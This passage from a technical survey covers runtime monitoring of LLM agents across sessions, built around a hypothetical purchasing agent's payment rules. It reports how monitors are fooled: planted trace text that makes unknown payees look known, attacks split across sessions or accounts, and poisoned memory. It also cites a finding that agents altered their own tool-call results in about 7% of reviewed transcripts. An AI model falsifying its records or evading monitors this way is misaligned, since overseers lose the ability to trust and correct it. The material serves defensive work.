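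The audit found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. All three collections recorded the order of calls but had no real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule like R1, which has a 24-hour limit.

The text of the runs contains almost no approvals. An AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone, so nobody has an opportunity to approve a proposed action. STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, but a search of those messages found permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

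Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The runs average 7.08 user messages, and in 52.5% of them the user explicitly permits the change before the agent makes it. Approvals can therefore be recorded when the task gives someone a turn to approve. τ-bench has no attack labels, so the study could not measure attack detection on it.

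*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, records confirmations more carefully. An agent prepares a draft, such as a bank dispute, and the software submits it only after a simulated customer confirms the important details. The log stores the confirmation with a fingerprint of the draft's content and numbers all events in order. Across seven models and 840 runs, 55.5% of runs reached the right result but broke a required procedure, and only 13.8% got both the result and the procedure right. A monitor can tell from the sequence numbers that a confirmation came before a submission, but not whether the confirmation was less than 24 hours old.

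Explicit records can help a monitor detect more violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company deposits money that users receive if its agent breaks a registered rule. The scheme's checks found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one when they used the records that agents normally produce. When the software also emitted authorisations and other relevant facts as structured records, the share rose to 79.8%, while false positives rose only from 6.7% to 7.4%.

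### Checking where a payee came from

Some history was available in AgentDojo even without approvals. In two of its banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an attacker's email. The last call, viewed on its own, looks equally ordinary in both runs.

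Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the generic payment obligation with one about the payee:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known(p) )

The new rule counts a payee as known if the account number appeared earlier in a structured recipient or sender field. Compared with the generic rule, it reduced the share of benign banking runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The benign percentages come from only 25 runs, but the drop in false alarms is well supported. Across 700 benign banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. It cannot add any, because it flags only transfers that the generic rule also flags.

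A similar check on email recipients lowered the benign firing rate from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. Both checks reduce false alarms but also detection. They also treat a genuine new supplier like any other unknown party, so a company would still need a way to confirm new payees.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong value can come from trusted material even without an attack. For example, the purchasing agent could take an account number from the company's own records and still pay the wrong supplier. A check on origin therefore supplements R1's approval but cannot replace it.

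### When the recorded history is false

A check on history depends on the history being genuine. An attacker who can get text into the trace that the monitor mistakes for a trusted record can make an unknown payee look like a known one. In the study's tests, inserting such text reversed the verdict in 94.0% of 403 flagged banking runs and 99.0% of 203 flagged email runs.

The revised rule ties each value to a lookup. A payee now counts as known only if a query the agent made returned the account number, so planted text no longer counts. The evasion rate fell to zero in both sets of runs, while the detection rate and the rate of firing on benign activity did not change. The result covers only the type of attack tested, and the rule gives no protection if the system that answers the query is compromised.

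The original and repaired checks produce identical verdicts on runs without this kind of tampering. A company that tested its monitor only on ordinary traffic would therefore not discover that the original check fails almost completely under attack.

The record of where data came from can also get lost as the agent works with it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) labels every value with its origin and how far to trust it. When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their origins, and ordinary processing never raises the level of trust. These labels would suit R4, because the file of delivery notes would be labelled with the customer database as one of its origins, whatever the file is called.

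The agent can also create false records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. A monitor's events should therefore come from software that the agent cannot change. The recorder in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* sits between the agent's planning and the tools and captures each call directly. A further safeguard, from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), is to count an event as executed only if it points to evidence, such as a particular tool call or a stored file.

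Hua and colleagues use signed checkpoints to detect tampering with the log after recording. After every new record, the software computes a fingerprint of all the records so far, signs it together with the session identifier and the number of records, and sends it to the user. If someone later changes or deletes a record, the log's fingerprint no longer matches the user's copy. The checkpoints do not detect records that were false from the start or actions that the software never logged.

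Approvals need the most care, because one false approval can let an unapproved payment pass the monitor. In *LEANGUARD*, the surrounding software shows the user the exact action and its arguments, and stores the user's confirmation with them. Each confirmation is valid once, for that action only, and text in a tool's output never counts as confirmation. R1 is looser because it accepts any approval for the payee from the previous 24 hours. Keeping the same kind of record would let the company limit each approval to one payment.

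In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records. One approval left out the user's payment limit, so the guard allowed calls it should have flagged, even though its logic has a formal proof. A company would face the same risk if it had a model read managers' chat messages and decide whether they amount to approval. A button that creates the record directly avoids this risk.

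Sankar and colleagues also record a call before the tool runs, and add the outcome afterwards as successful, failed or unknown. This helps with R2. Suppose the agent sends 3,500 euros and its software crashes before the bank replies. A log of only completed payments would omit this one, and the restarted agent could pay again. Recording the call first keeps the 3,500 euros in the weekly total until somebody establishes what happened.

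### The twelve fields

From these gaps, Kekatos and colleagues derive a minimum of twelve fields for each event. The table applies their list to the purchasing agent:

| Field | What it would hold | Rules that need it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | Clock time of the act | R1, R2, R3 |
| actor | Who acted, such as the agent or a manager | R1 |
| tool | Name of the tool | All, to determine the type of act |
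| action | Type of act, such as payment or revocation | All |
| object | The payment, credential or file concerned | R2, R3, R4 |
| recipient | Payee or addressee | R1, R2, R4 |
| source | Where the data came from | R4 |
| approval_id | The approval that a payment relies on | R1 |
| session_id | The session in which the act took place | All, to combine logs |
| state_before | Condition beforehand, such as "login active" | R3 |
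| state_after | Condition afterwards, such as "login revoked" | R3 |
| trust_domain | Whether the information comes from a trusted system or from outside text | R1, R4 |

According to the study, the software that runs an agent has all of this information at the time of a tool call, so recording it adds little overhead. The two state fields guard against cases where a revocation is reported as successful but the login still works.

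The list omits the amount, which R2 needs. A monitor would have to take it from the call's arguments, as Li and colleagues do. R4 also needs a reliable list of which data is restricted and which addresses are outside the company, and no event field can supply that.

A company can't foresee every rule it will want to check, which is a reason to record more than today's rules require. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a factual account of each of 900 recorded runs without seeing any rules. A second model later checked new rules using only these accounts. It was more accurate than the same model rereading the full record on four of eight sets of rules, and not significantly different on the other four. The useful accounts included the recipients, amounts and files for each action. Checks failed when an account left out who had acted,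 or what a message or a long output contained. A larger model with the full record did better on rules that required counting orders and adding up payments, so R2 is safer with exact amounts in structured events.

Two of the twelve fields matter particularly for an agent that restarts, and the three attack collections have neither. The first is clock time. The order of events is often enough within one session, but R1 to R3 all measure hours or days across many sessions. To show the effect of clock time, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timed logs and applied a rule, much like R1, that a data export needs consent from the previous 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. The example shows that the monitor handles time limits correctly, but not how often agents break them.

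The log also has to record when an approval was given. If a manager approves a payment at 16:40 and the agent wakes and reads the message at 17:00, the approval's 24 hours should run from 16:40. If the recorder timestamps the approval when the agent reads it, the approval will last 20 minutes too long, or a whole weekend too long if the agent was switched off over the weekend. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) avoids this by storing the approval time in the approval record, along with the approver's identity and the text the approver saw.

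The session identifier is the second field, even though none of the four rules mentions sessions. Half-hourly timers produce well over a thousand session logs a month, and each log may number its events from one. Without the identifier, a monitor could confuse event 7 in one log with event 7 in another, and so count one payment twice or merge two payments into one. Missing logs would also be hard to notice, which is dangerous for R3 because an absent record changes its verdict. The log format in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) requires a session identifier and has an optional parent field, which links a delegated task to the run that started it. But two sessions that a timer starts half an hour apart may have no common parent, in which case the monitor needs other evidence that they belong to one history.

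## Deciding which sessions to judge together

Even with complete logs, a monitor has to link events, which means deciding which events from different sessions or accounts belong to one history. The three payments that breach R2, for example, may be in three separate session logs. A monitor misses such breaches if it links too little, but linking too much can lead it to blame one party for what another did.

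### What one session can show

Suppose a monitor reads one trace and either approves or blocks it. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of traces from clean runs, and P₁ that of traces from runs that break the rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the clean traces that the monitor approves and the violating traces that it blocks. Guessing scores 50%. If A is the set of traces that the monitor approves, then

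balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total-variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set A. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no trace could come from both. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

A monitor reaches this limit by approving exactly those traces that are more likely in clean runs than in violating ones. The inequality is a classical result in statistics and holds for every monitor that sees only the trace, however capable. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) used it to measure how much of the available evidence language models miss.

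For example, suppose a type A session saves an extract of customer records and a type B session emails a file to an outside firm. Each user runs two sessions. Benign users run either two of type A or two of type B, with equal probability, and misusers run one of each, in random order.

| What the monitor sees | Clean users | Misusers | TV | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A or B, equally often | A or B, equally often | 0 | 50% |
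| Both sessions | AA or BB | AB or BA | 1 | 100% |
| Both sessions, if a fifth of benign users also run one of each | 80% AA or BB, 20% AB or BA | AB or BA | 0.8 | 90% |

In the last row, a monitor that blocks every mixed pair catches all the misusers and clears 80% of the benign users, for an average of 90%. But when misusers are rare, most of the users it blocks are benign. If 10 users in 1,000 are misusers, it blocks all 10 and also 198 benign users. To do better, it would need more evidence, such as whether the emailed file contained the saved extract.

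Real monitors show a similar drop in detection when the evidence is spread across sessions. The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has 26 attacks in which at least one session looks wrong by itself, and a model judging each session separately caught all 26. The researchers then reworded the revealing sessions so that, as far as possible, none looked wrong alone, and the same judge caught 14. Joining the records was not enough, since a model that read the full log of all the sessions caught only 13. A model that read a selected part of the records caught 19.

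### Language models measured against the limit

Xu tested whether nine language models, acting as monitors, could tell when an assistant's answer to one customer contained another customer's data. The data covered 40 types of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. For each test, Xu drew two of the four values and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. A leaked value then looks exactly like a correct one, so TV is 0. In a chosen share of the leaks, Xu instead used a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. TV equals that share, so the limit is known exactly.

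When TV was 0, all nine models scored about 50%, which was the best possible result. When TV was 1, the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked each value against the list for its field scored 100%.

Much of this shortfall came from the instructions. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. When TV was 0, the same instruction made no difference, as the inequality requires. More capable models did not come noticeably closer to the limit, but with nine models the test could have detected only a strong relationship. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, so the scores may understate what current models can do, although the limit doesn't depend on the model.

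### Rules that need a second execution

Rules R1 to R4 concern what the agent did, so a long enough history can show whether it followed them. Other rules compare what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. Two examples are "one customer's data must not affect another customer's answer" and "the agent must work equally well whether or not it believes it is being tested". Computer scientists call these rules 2-safety hyperproperties because showing a breach requires comparing two executions.

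Xu gave the monitors a second run by changing the other customer's data and repeating the same request. Some monitors also received a rule to block the answer if the stated value differed between the two runs.

| Evidence | No comparison rule | With the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One execution | 50.5% | 50.4%, with the second run only imagined |
| Two executions | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One execution and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% (six models) |

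Both the extra evidence and the rule were necessary. Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The model usually repeated the value it had already read.

Longer transcripts didn't help either. Xu varied their length from 2 to 64 turns, and monitors given one execution scored between 49.6% and 50.3% throughout. With two executions and the rule, two of seven models lost up to 39 points as the transcripts grew, while the other five stayed level or improved. A company would have to test its chosen model at the lengths it expects, since scores on short transcripts did not predict which models would do worse on long ones.

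Running the agent a second time also has practical problems. Language models word their answers differently each time, so the monitor needs a rule for which differences matter. When it compared only the requested value, it detected 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When it compared the whole answer, it detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but blocked 75.7% of clean answers. These transcripts were artificial, and a real agent is harder to run twice. The purchasing agent could not repeat a payment just for a comparison, so its second run would need simulated tools.

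### Five kinds of link

For R1 to R4, the monitor needs to find the rest of the same history. Process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs, has long faced this difficulty when working out which events belong to the same case if nobody recorded a case identifier. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (2022) calls this the correlation problem.

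A task identifier would link sessions most directly, but agent software often lacks one. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, whose tasks may take several sessions. They found that neither the agents' own transcripts nor the logs of gateways, the programs that pass requests to a model, include a task identifier by default.

Their prototype matches the two kinds of log by time, model name and length of text, and they have not measured how often it mismatches them. Some records have no counterpart. During a 93-day trial, the gateway captured only 91 of 6,775 requests, because the others used subscription logins that bypassed it. A company running its own agent can avoid most of this guesswork by creating an identifier when a task starts and copying it into every session that continues the task.

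The other links are accounts, objects such as payees, saved data and similar content. Each can split one history or merge several:

| Link | Splits one history when | Merges separate histories when |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | The software treats a continuation as a new task | One broad task, such as "handle purchasing", covers everything |
| Account | One party has several accounts | Several people share an account |
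| Payee or other object | A supplier changes its name or bank account | Several suppliers collect money through one payment service |
| Saved file or memory | The agent rewords or copies content and the source is lost | Many tasks read the same template |
| Similar content | The same work appears in different words | Unrelated people ask for the same thing |

Whether it is worse to split one supplier's history or to merge the histories of two suppliers depends on the rule. Under R2, splitting makes the monitor miss a breach, while merging may make it report one that did not occur. Under R1, splitting separates a payment from its approval and causes a false alarm, while merging makes the monitor miss a breach because it counts one supplier's approval towards a payment to another.

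A monitor can combine several links into a score. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) specifies, but does not implement, a method for linking the sessions of an intruder in a cloud system. The method looks for earlier sessions with the same identity or credential, and gives a higher score to those that are close in time and form a plausible sequence, such as a search followed by a retrieval. A session that arrives late is added to the existing history without rewriting it. Scoring by time would suit the purchasing agent poorly, because a week separates the saved customer data from the email that breaks R4, and a score that falls quickly with time would weaken the link the monitor needs between them.

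Even with perfect identifiers, there is more than one way to group events, because one event can belong to several histories. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (van der Aalst and Berti, 2020) gives the example of an order for three items that a shop picks and ships separately. Grouping the log by item makes placing the order appear three times, while grouping it by order mixes together the picking and shipping of different items.

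The same choice can cause false alarms for R2. If the agent makes one payment of 4,500 euros for three invoices, grouping by invoice copies the payment into three histories. A monitor that added them up would count 13,500 euros and report a breach. Grouping can also lose events. *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023) points out that a purchase request that never becomes an order disappears from a log organised by order. Similarly, a log organised by purchase would omit a login that the agent created for another reason, so the monitor for R3 would never start timing the deadline.

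Van der Aalst and Berti's solution is to record every object an event concerns and group the events later. The log would store the payment above once, with its payee and all three invoices. R2 could then group events by payee and R3 by credential, using the same log. This fits the event record's object and recipient fields, provided they can hold more than one value.

### Labels that travel with the data

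R4 needs a link that still works after a change of name. The agent saves customer data on day 17 and emails delivery notes containing that data on day 24, and the two sessions might not share a task identifier. Data-flow labels, which pass from the customer database to anything made from it, can connect the sessions, but only if the labels persist from day 17 to day 24.

Many labelling systems keep their labels only while a program runs, so the labels disappear when the session ends. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, saves them. In one of its test cases, an agent stores a confidential forecast in its long-term memory on day 1, with revenue of 84.6 million dollars for a project. On day 4 a new session retrieves the note and puts the figure in a report. NeuroTaint works in four steps:

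1. It labels the forecast with its source when the agent first reads it.
2. It stores the label beside the memory entry, and saves a graph of where each piece of data came from.
3. It reloads the graph when the next session begins and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note.
4. It checks whether the labelled content reached the report.

The last step matters because retrieving a note doesn't prove that the agent used it. NeuroTaint looks first for exact or partial copies and then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action without the labelled content.

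Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from a source to a sensitive action. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flows found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that judges flows mainly from the types of tool involved. The researchers built these scenarios to cover the flows NeuroTaint targets, and the two systems were almost equal on two existing benchmarks of unsafe actions.

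Most of the missed flows involved text that had been reworded repeatedly, and most false alarms came from text that was merely on the same topic. NeuroTaint also examines runs only after they finish, so it could report the day 24 email but could not check it before it was sent, as R4 requires.

A label can be lost when memory entries are repeatedly reworded. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory entry and records which earlier entries influenced it, and how strongly. The signature proves that the agent wrote a summary but doesn't identify its sources, so the second record is necessary. A new entry inherits an earlier entry's label if that entry's influence on it is above a set threshold. In one simulated case, the measured influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further rewording. A threshold of 0.3 would preserve the label through four rewordings and lose it at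 the fifth, when the influence is about 0.22. For chains of five, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold no higher than 0.1.

A lower threshold, however, spreads labels to more entries, and can spread them so far that the agent becomes useless. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict policy on an email assistant whose memory an attacker might have contaminated. The policy's labels mark untrusted text instead of confidential data, but they persist and spread in a similar way. Once a session reads the inbox or retrieves a labelled memory, the policy blocks all outgoing email for the rest of that session.

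No attack succeeded under this policy. However, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a searchable memory, average performance on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71%, and every task that involved reading an email and then replying failed. The purchasing agent spends much of its time answering suppliers, so it could hardly work under such a policy.

Labels therefore need a controlled way to lose their effect. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that never changes the label on a stored entry. The agent can use an untrusted value in a sensitive action only after a person, or a model acting as a verifier, has seen and confirmed that exact value for that tool. Jiang and colleagues proved this property and checked the proof with the program Lean, but the proof assumes that each confirmation is right. Confirmations also have no time limit and are not tied to one task, so they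 would not replace the approvals in R1, which expire after 24 hours.

Software can track the history of saved files in a similar way. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores a record of each file's origin outside the folders the agent can change. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. When a later session opens a file with the same hash, the software shows the agent where the file came from. Before certain actions, a separate model also compares the request with the user's task and the original documents.

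Together these measures cut the share of successful attacks from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. The agent may still ignore the advice, so a company that wanted R4 enforced would have to block the email itself. A hash also identifies only one version of a file. If another program edits the delivery notes between sessions, the hash changes and the monitor needs a record of that edit to keep the link.

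### When the records cannot reveal a link

All these links depend on evidence in the records, and users of a public AI service may leave none. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful tasks made up of requests that are each acceptable alone. It proves that the same records can come from one party or from several independent ones, and that no monitor restricted to those records can tell which.

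The proof considers a set of records in which the answers would together complete a harmful task, but no account received all of them. It compares two ways these records could arise. In one, a single party controls the accounts and combines the answers outside the service. In the other, the accounts belong to people with no connection to each other. The text, account names, times and order of the requests are identical in both cases.

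The same monitor, given the same random numbers if it uses any, makes the same first decision in both worlds because its first input is the same. The records therefore stay identical, and every later decision is the same too. If the monitor releases all the answers, somebody completes the harmful task in one world and nobody does in the other. A monitor that blocks everything prevents the harm, but it still cannot distinguish the two worlds.

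In Xu's terms, the total variation distance (TV) between the two worlds is 0, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 50%. The same limit applies to anything the service calculates from the same records, including summaries, similarity scores and a stronger model's judgement. Better analysis of those records can reveal what a request is for but not who will combine the answers.

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 ordinary requests for the same kinds of help. They considered a policy usable only if it blocked at most 1% of those ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy, including one that knew exactly what each request contributed to a task, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. A reference policy that also knew who received each answer stopped every attack without blocking any ordinary request, so that information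 accounted for the entire difference. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers had to assign the accounts themselves because public data do not show who shares answers. The experiment provides little evidence about how common such misuse is.

The prospects are better when ordinary users return regularly under stable identities, because the records then contain some evidence about who is who. Sun and colleagues found that this made a useful defence possible against an attacker who did not adapt, but the defence stopped working against attackers who could learn from the service's decisions. Clustering methods can still pick out groups of accounts with similar content for human review, but that similarity cannot prove that the accounts belong together.

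The purchasing agent's own sessions don't raise this problem, because the company starts them all and can label them, but the company's suppliers might. If two payees each receive 6,000 euros in one week, the payment log is the same whether they are unrelated or have one owner. R2 sets a limit per payee, so the payments comply with it in either case. To enforce a limit per owner, the company would need evidence from outside the log, such as a register of company ownership.

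### Identity checks, privacy and access

For a public service, the equivalent evidence is often a reliable identity. A service that verifies its users can link accounts that belong to the same person, but it must then hold sensitive documents, and people without accepted documents lose access. Sun and colleagues list other sources of evidence, including payment, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials. Requiring payment excludes people who cannot pay. A privacy-preserving credential could let users prove that they hold only one account without revealing their names. The service would then hold less data, but somebody would still have to issue the credential.

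A service can also limit what users can do with its answers, for example by restricting tools, running code in a closed environment or requiring authorisation for a particular purpose. It can do this without knowing which accounts belong together. Since most users do nothing harmful, it makes sense to use these limits first and reserve identity checks for the functions that could do the most damage. This keeps ordinary use open, but the service will miss some harmful combinations of requests that each seem harmless.

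Linking sessions also reduces employees' privacy, because the joined history of an agent's work shows what its human colleagues did. Hou and colleagues warn that managers could use such records to rank staff. They propose voluntary collection, a minimum group size for any reported statistic, time limits on keeping raw transcripts and a ban on ranking individuals. Voluntary collection would not work for R1, since a manager who opted out would leave payments without a recorded approval. The company can still limit what it links. Checking R2 requires only payees, amounts, times and payment identifiers, and checking R1 also requires the approvals and who gave them. Neither rule requires the monitor to keep the conversations in which staff discussed the purchase.

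## Carrying the monitor's state through restarts and context compaction

After a company decides which sessions belong together, it still has to carry the monitor's state from one session to the next. A hard reset restarts the monitor and wipes its state. A soft reset starts a new evaluation of a rule but keeps the monitor's information about the past. If the monitor runs inside the agent's process and saves nothing, every restart of the agent is a hard reset for the monitor.

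### What a hard reset does to R1, R2 and R3

Suppose a hard reset interrupts the monitor in each of these cases:

| Rule | Before the reset | After the reset | Correct verdict | Wiped monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A manager approves a supplier at 17:00 | The agent pays the supplier at 09:00 the next day | No breach: the approval is 16 hours old | False alarm: no approval on record |
| R2 | The agent pays a supplier 6,000 euros on day 2 | It pays the same supplier 6,000 euros on day 5 | Breach: 12,000 euros within 7 days | Missed breach: the total is 6,000 euros |
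| R3 | The agent creates a credential | Nobody revokes it | Breach after 72 hours | Missed breach: no deadline is running |

The kind of error the monitor makes depends on what it has lost. If it loses an approval, it raises a false alarm about the payment that the approval allowed. It misses a breach if it loses a running total, a prohibition or a pending duty, because it needs these records to detect the breach.

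An out-of-date copy of the state can cause either error. Suppose the monitor saves its state at 17:30, the manager withdraws the approval at 18:00, and the monitor then crashes and reloads the 17:30 copy. That copy lacks the withdrawal, which is a prohibition, so the monitor accepts the payment the next morning. If the copy instead lacks a credential's revocation, the monitor keeps waiting for it and raises a false alarm when the 72 hours run out.

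After a single hard reset, the monitor can judge R1 correctly again within 24 hours, because by then every earlier approval would have expired. R2 takes seven days. For R3, the monitor handles new credentials correctly at once, but it never reports the old one, however long it stays live. R4 doesn't recover either, since the saved customer data stays restricted. If the monitor restarts empty every half hour, along with the agent, it never regains the history it needs for any of the rules. R2 then becomes a limit of 10,000 euros per half hour, and the agent could pay one supplier 3.36 million euros a week without an alarm.

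### Resets that keep the history

A monitor may need a reset even if nothing has crashed. Once the agent breaks R2 on day 5, the verdict is final, so the monitor reports "violated" for the rest of the month and does not report a second breach. Staff could restart the monitor after dealing with the first breach, but in most tools that would also erase its record of the payments.

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, designed a monitor with a soft reset. The monitor normally checks whether a rule holds from the first event of the trace. When a reset signal arrives with a later event, it checks whether the rule holds from that event on. It keeps the earlier history, so operators such as "once" and "since" can still refer to events before the reset.

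For R2, a soft reset on day 10 would clear the old verdict but keep the day 5 payment. If the agent then paid the supplier 5,000 euros on day 11, the monitor would count 11,000 euros in seven days and report a new breach. After a hard reset on day 10, it would count only the 5,000 euros. After a soft reset on day 6, the monitor would report a violation immediately, because both payments of 6,000 euros would still be inside the window.

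The method relies on belief states. A belief state is the set of all states the system could be in, given what the monitor has observed and an assumption about how the system behaves. For a rule φ, the monitor keeps two such sets. The set r_φ contains the possible states in runs that satisfy φ from the reference point, and r_¬φ contains those in runs that break it. The verdict depends on which sets are empty:

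| r_φ | r_¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not empty | Not empty | Undecided |
| Not empty | Empty | Satisfied, under the assumption |
| Empty | Not empty | Violated, under the assumption |
| Empty | Empty | The system has broken the assumption |

At a reset, the monitor merges the sets:

r = r_φ ∪ r_¬φ

The merged set r no longer separates runs that kept the rule from runs that broke it, but it still holds everything the observations revealed about the system. The monitor moves r forward by one event, then splits it again according to whether φ holds from the new reference point. It can't go back to its starting condition, because that condition treats everything about the past as false and would overwrite the history.

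Cimatti and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "p never occurs" and the assumption "p occurs at most once". For example, p could be the use of a single-use emergency payment code that the agent is supposed to leave alone. Their monitor has six states, numbered 0 to 5, and starts in state 1. The last column shows a monitor that the company wipes at the moment of the reset:

| Event | State | Verdict with a soft reset | Verdict with a hard reset |
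|---|---|---|---|
| No p | 2 | Undecided | Undecided |
| p | 3 | Violated | Violated |
| No p | 4 | Violated | Violated |
| No p, with the reset signal | 5 | Satisfied | Undecided |
| p again | 0 | Assumption broken | Violated |

After the soft reset, the monitor can report "satisfied" because the agent has already used the code and is assumed to be unable to use it again. If p occurs again, the fourth verdict shows that this assumption was wrong. The wiped monitor has no record of the first use, so it reports an ordinary violation, which doesn't reveal that the bank accepts the code twice.

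The monitor can also reset at every event. It then checks each event separately with the full past available, which suits R1. One unapproved payment raises one alarm, and the next payment passes if it has a current approval.

Belief states also let the monitor handle missing records. An observation may show only that the system took a step, not what happened. If two hours of the purchasing agent's log are missing, this monitor can keep every possibility open and report "undecided", whereas a wiped monitor behaves as if nothing had happened. A good model of the system can narrow the possibilities. In a simulated bottling line, a monitor with a model of the line reported a missing ingredient at step 6, while one without a model reported it at step 10, though neither could observe the fault directly.

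The published algorithm covers propositional temporal logic, which can't express payees, amounts or clock times, so it can't run R1 to R3 as written. Cimatti and colleagues tested it on standard rule patterns and the bottling line, long before agents of this kind existed. Separating a verdict from the history behind it still applies to richer rules.

### Saving the state and replaying the log

A soft reset only helps if the history survives a crash. The monitor should save its state after each event, together with the number of the last event it processed. It has to write both in a single step that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. Suppose the monitor saves the new total after the 6,000-euro payment on day 2 and crashes before saving the event number. On restarting, it reads the same event again and counts the payment twice, for 12,000 euros. If it instead saves the number first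 and crashes before saving the total, the payment is never counted.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that if every update to the stored state of a tool-call checker is indivisible, no restart can leave the checker with half an update, and restarts, retries and repeated deliveries do not change its state. The proof depends on storage that makes each update indivisible. Ordinary databases offer this, but a plain file that the program overwrites may not.

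Software often sends an event again when it receives no confirmation that the first copy arrived. The monitor needs a unique identifier for each event so it can ignore copies. For R2, it also needs the bank's reference for each payment, because the payment tool and the bank statement may report the same payment as two different events. If the agent itself repeats a payment after a crash, the bank issues a second reference, and both payments count because the supplier received both.

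The timing of a shutdown also matters. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that frees memory by shutting down agents' working environments and rebuilding them later. It shuts an environment down only after the current action and every process it started have ended and the outcome has been recorded. If an agent depends on something that a rebuild would lose, such as a background server, the system leaves the environment running. A crash can still happen in the middle of an action, so the log has to mark payments whose outcome is unknown.

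After a crash, the monitor can rebuild its state in this order:

1. Load the latest saved state and the number of its last event.
2. Read the log from the next event onwards, in order of time, and skip copies.
3. Before applying each event, move the monitor's clock to the event's timestamp and report any deadline that expired on the way.
4. At the end of the log, move the clock to the present and check the deadlines again.
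5. Resume live monitoring.

The third step prevents two errors with R3. Suppose the agent creates a login at 10:00 on day 12, so the deadline is 10:00 on day 15, and the monitor is off from day 13 to day 16. If the monitor checked deadlines before reading the log, it would raise a false alarm if the agent had revoked the login on day 14. If it read the whole log before checking deadlines, it would not notice that a revocation at 11:00 on day 15 was an hour late, because the login would already appear closed.

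The monitor should store each deadline as a date and time. If it stored "47 hours left" and stopped counting while it was off, shutting it down for a weekend would delay the deadline by a weekend, while the delivery firm could still use the login. A small program separate from the agent should wake the monitor when a deadline arrives.

Replay works only if the log contains everything that affects the monitor's state. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a business in a simulated marketplace, describes a case where the log was insufficient for restoring agents in the middle of a run. A database copy was enough to restore the marketplace, but the log and the agent's files were not enough to rebuild the state of the surrounding software exactly, so the benchmark also restores the exact text that the model had in view. A monitor for R4 could have a similar problem if it uses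 a language model to identify files that contain restricted data, because the model may classify a file differently during replay. Saving the model's original answer as an event solves this.

The framework in *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) rebuilds a suspended task only from its checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and discards whatever was in memory. This avoids conflicts between two versions of the state, but R2's total would omit any payment made after the last checkpoint. The framework also emits a structured event at each change of phase. If these events included payments, a monitor could replay them to add the missing payments to the total.

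### Restoring an old agent and changing a rule

A company may deliberately return an agent to an earlier checkpoint, for example after the agent has made a mess of its files. The monitor's state must not be rolled back too, because restoring the agent doesn't undo its outside actions. If the company restores the agent on day 5 to its condition on day 1, the supplier still has the 6,000 euros that the agent paid on day 2. *StateM* can repeat recovery steps but cannot automatically reverse an agent's outside actions. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs, keeps its audit records and its records of outside effects when it restores a checkpoint.

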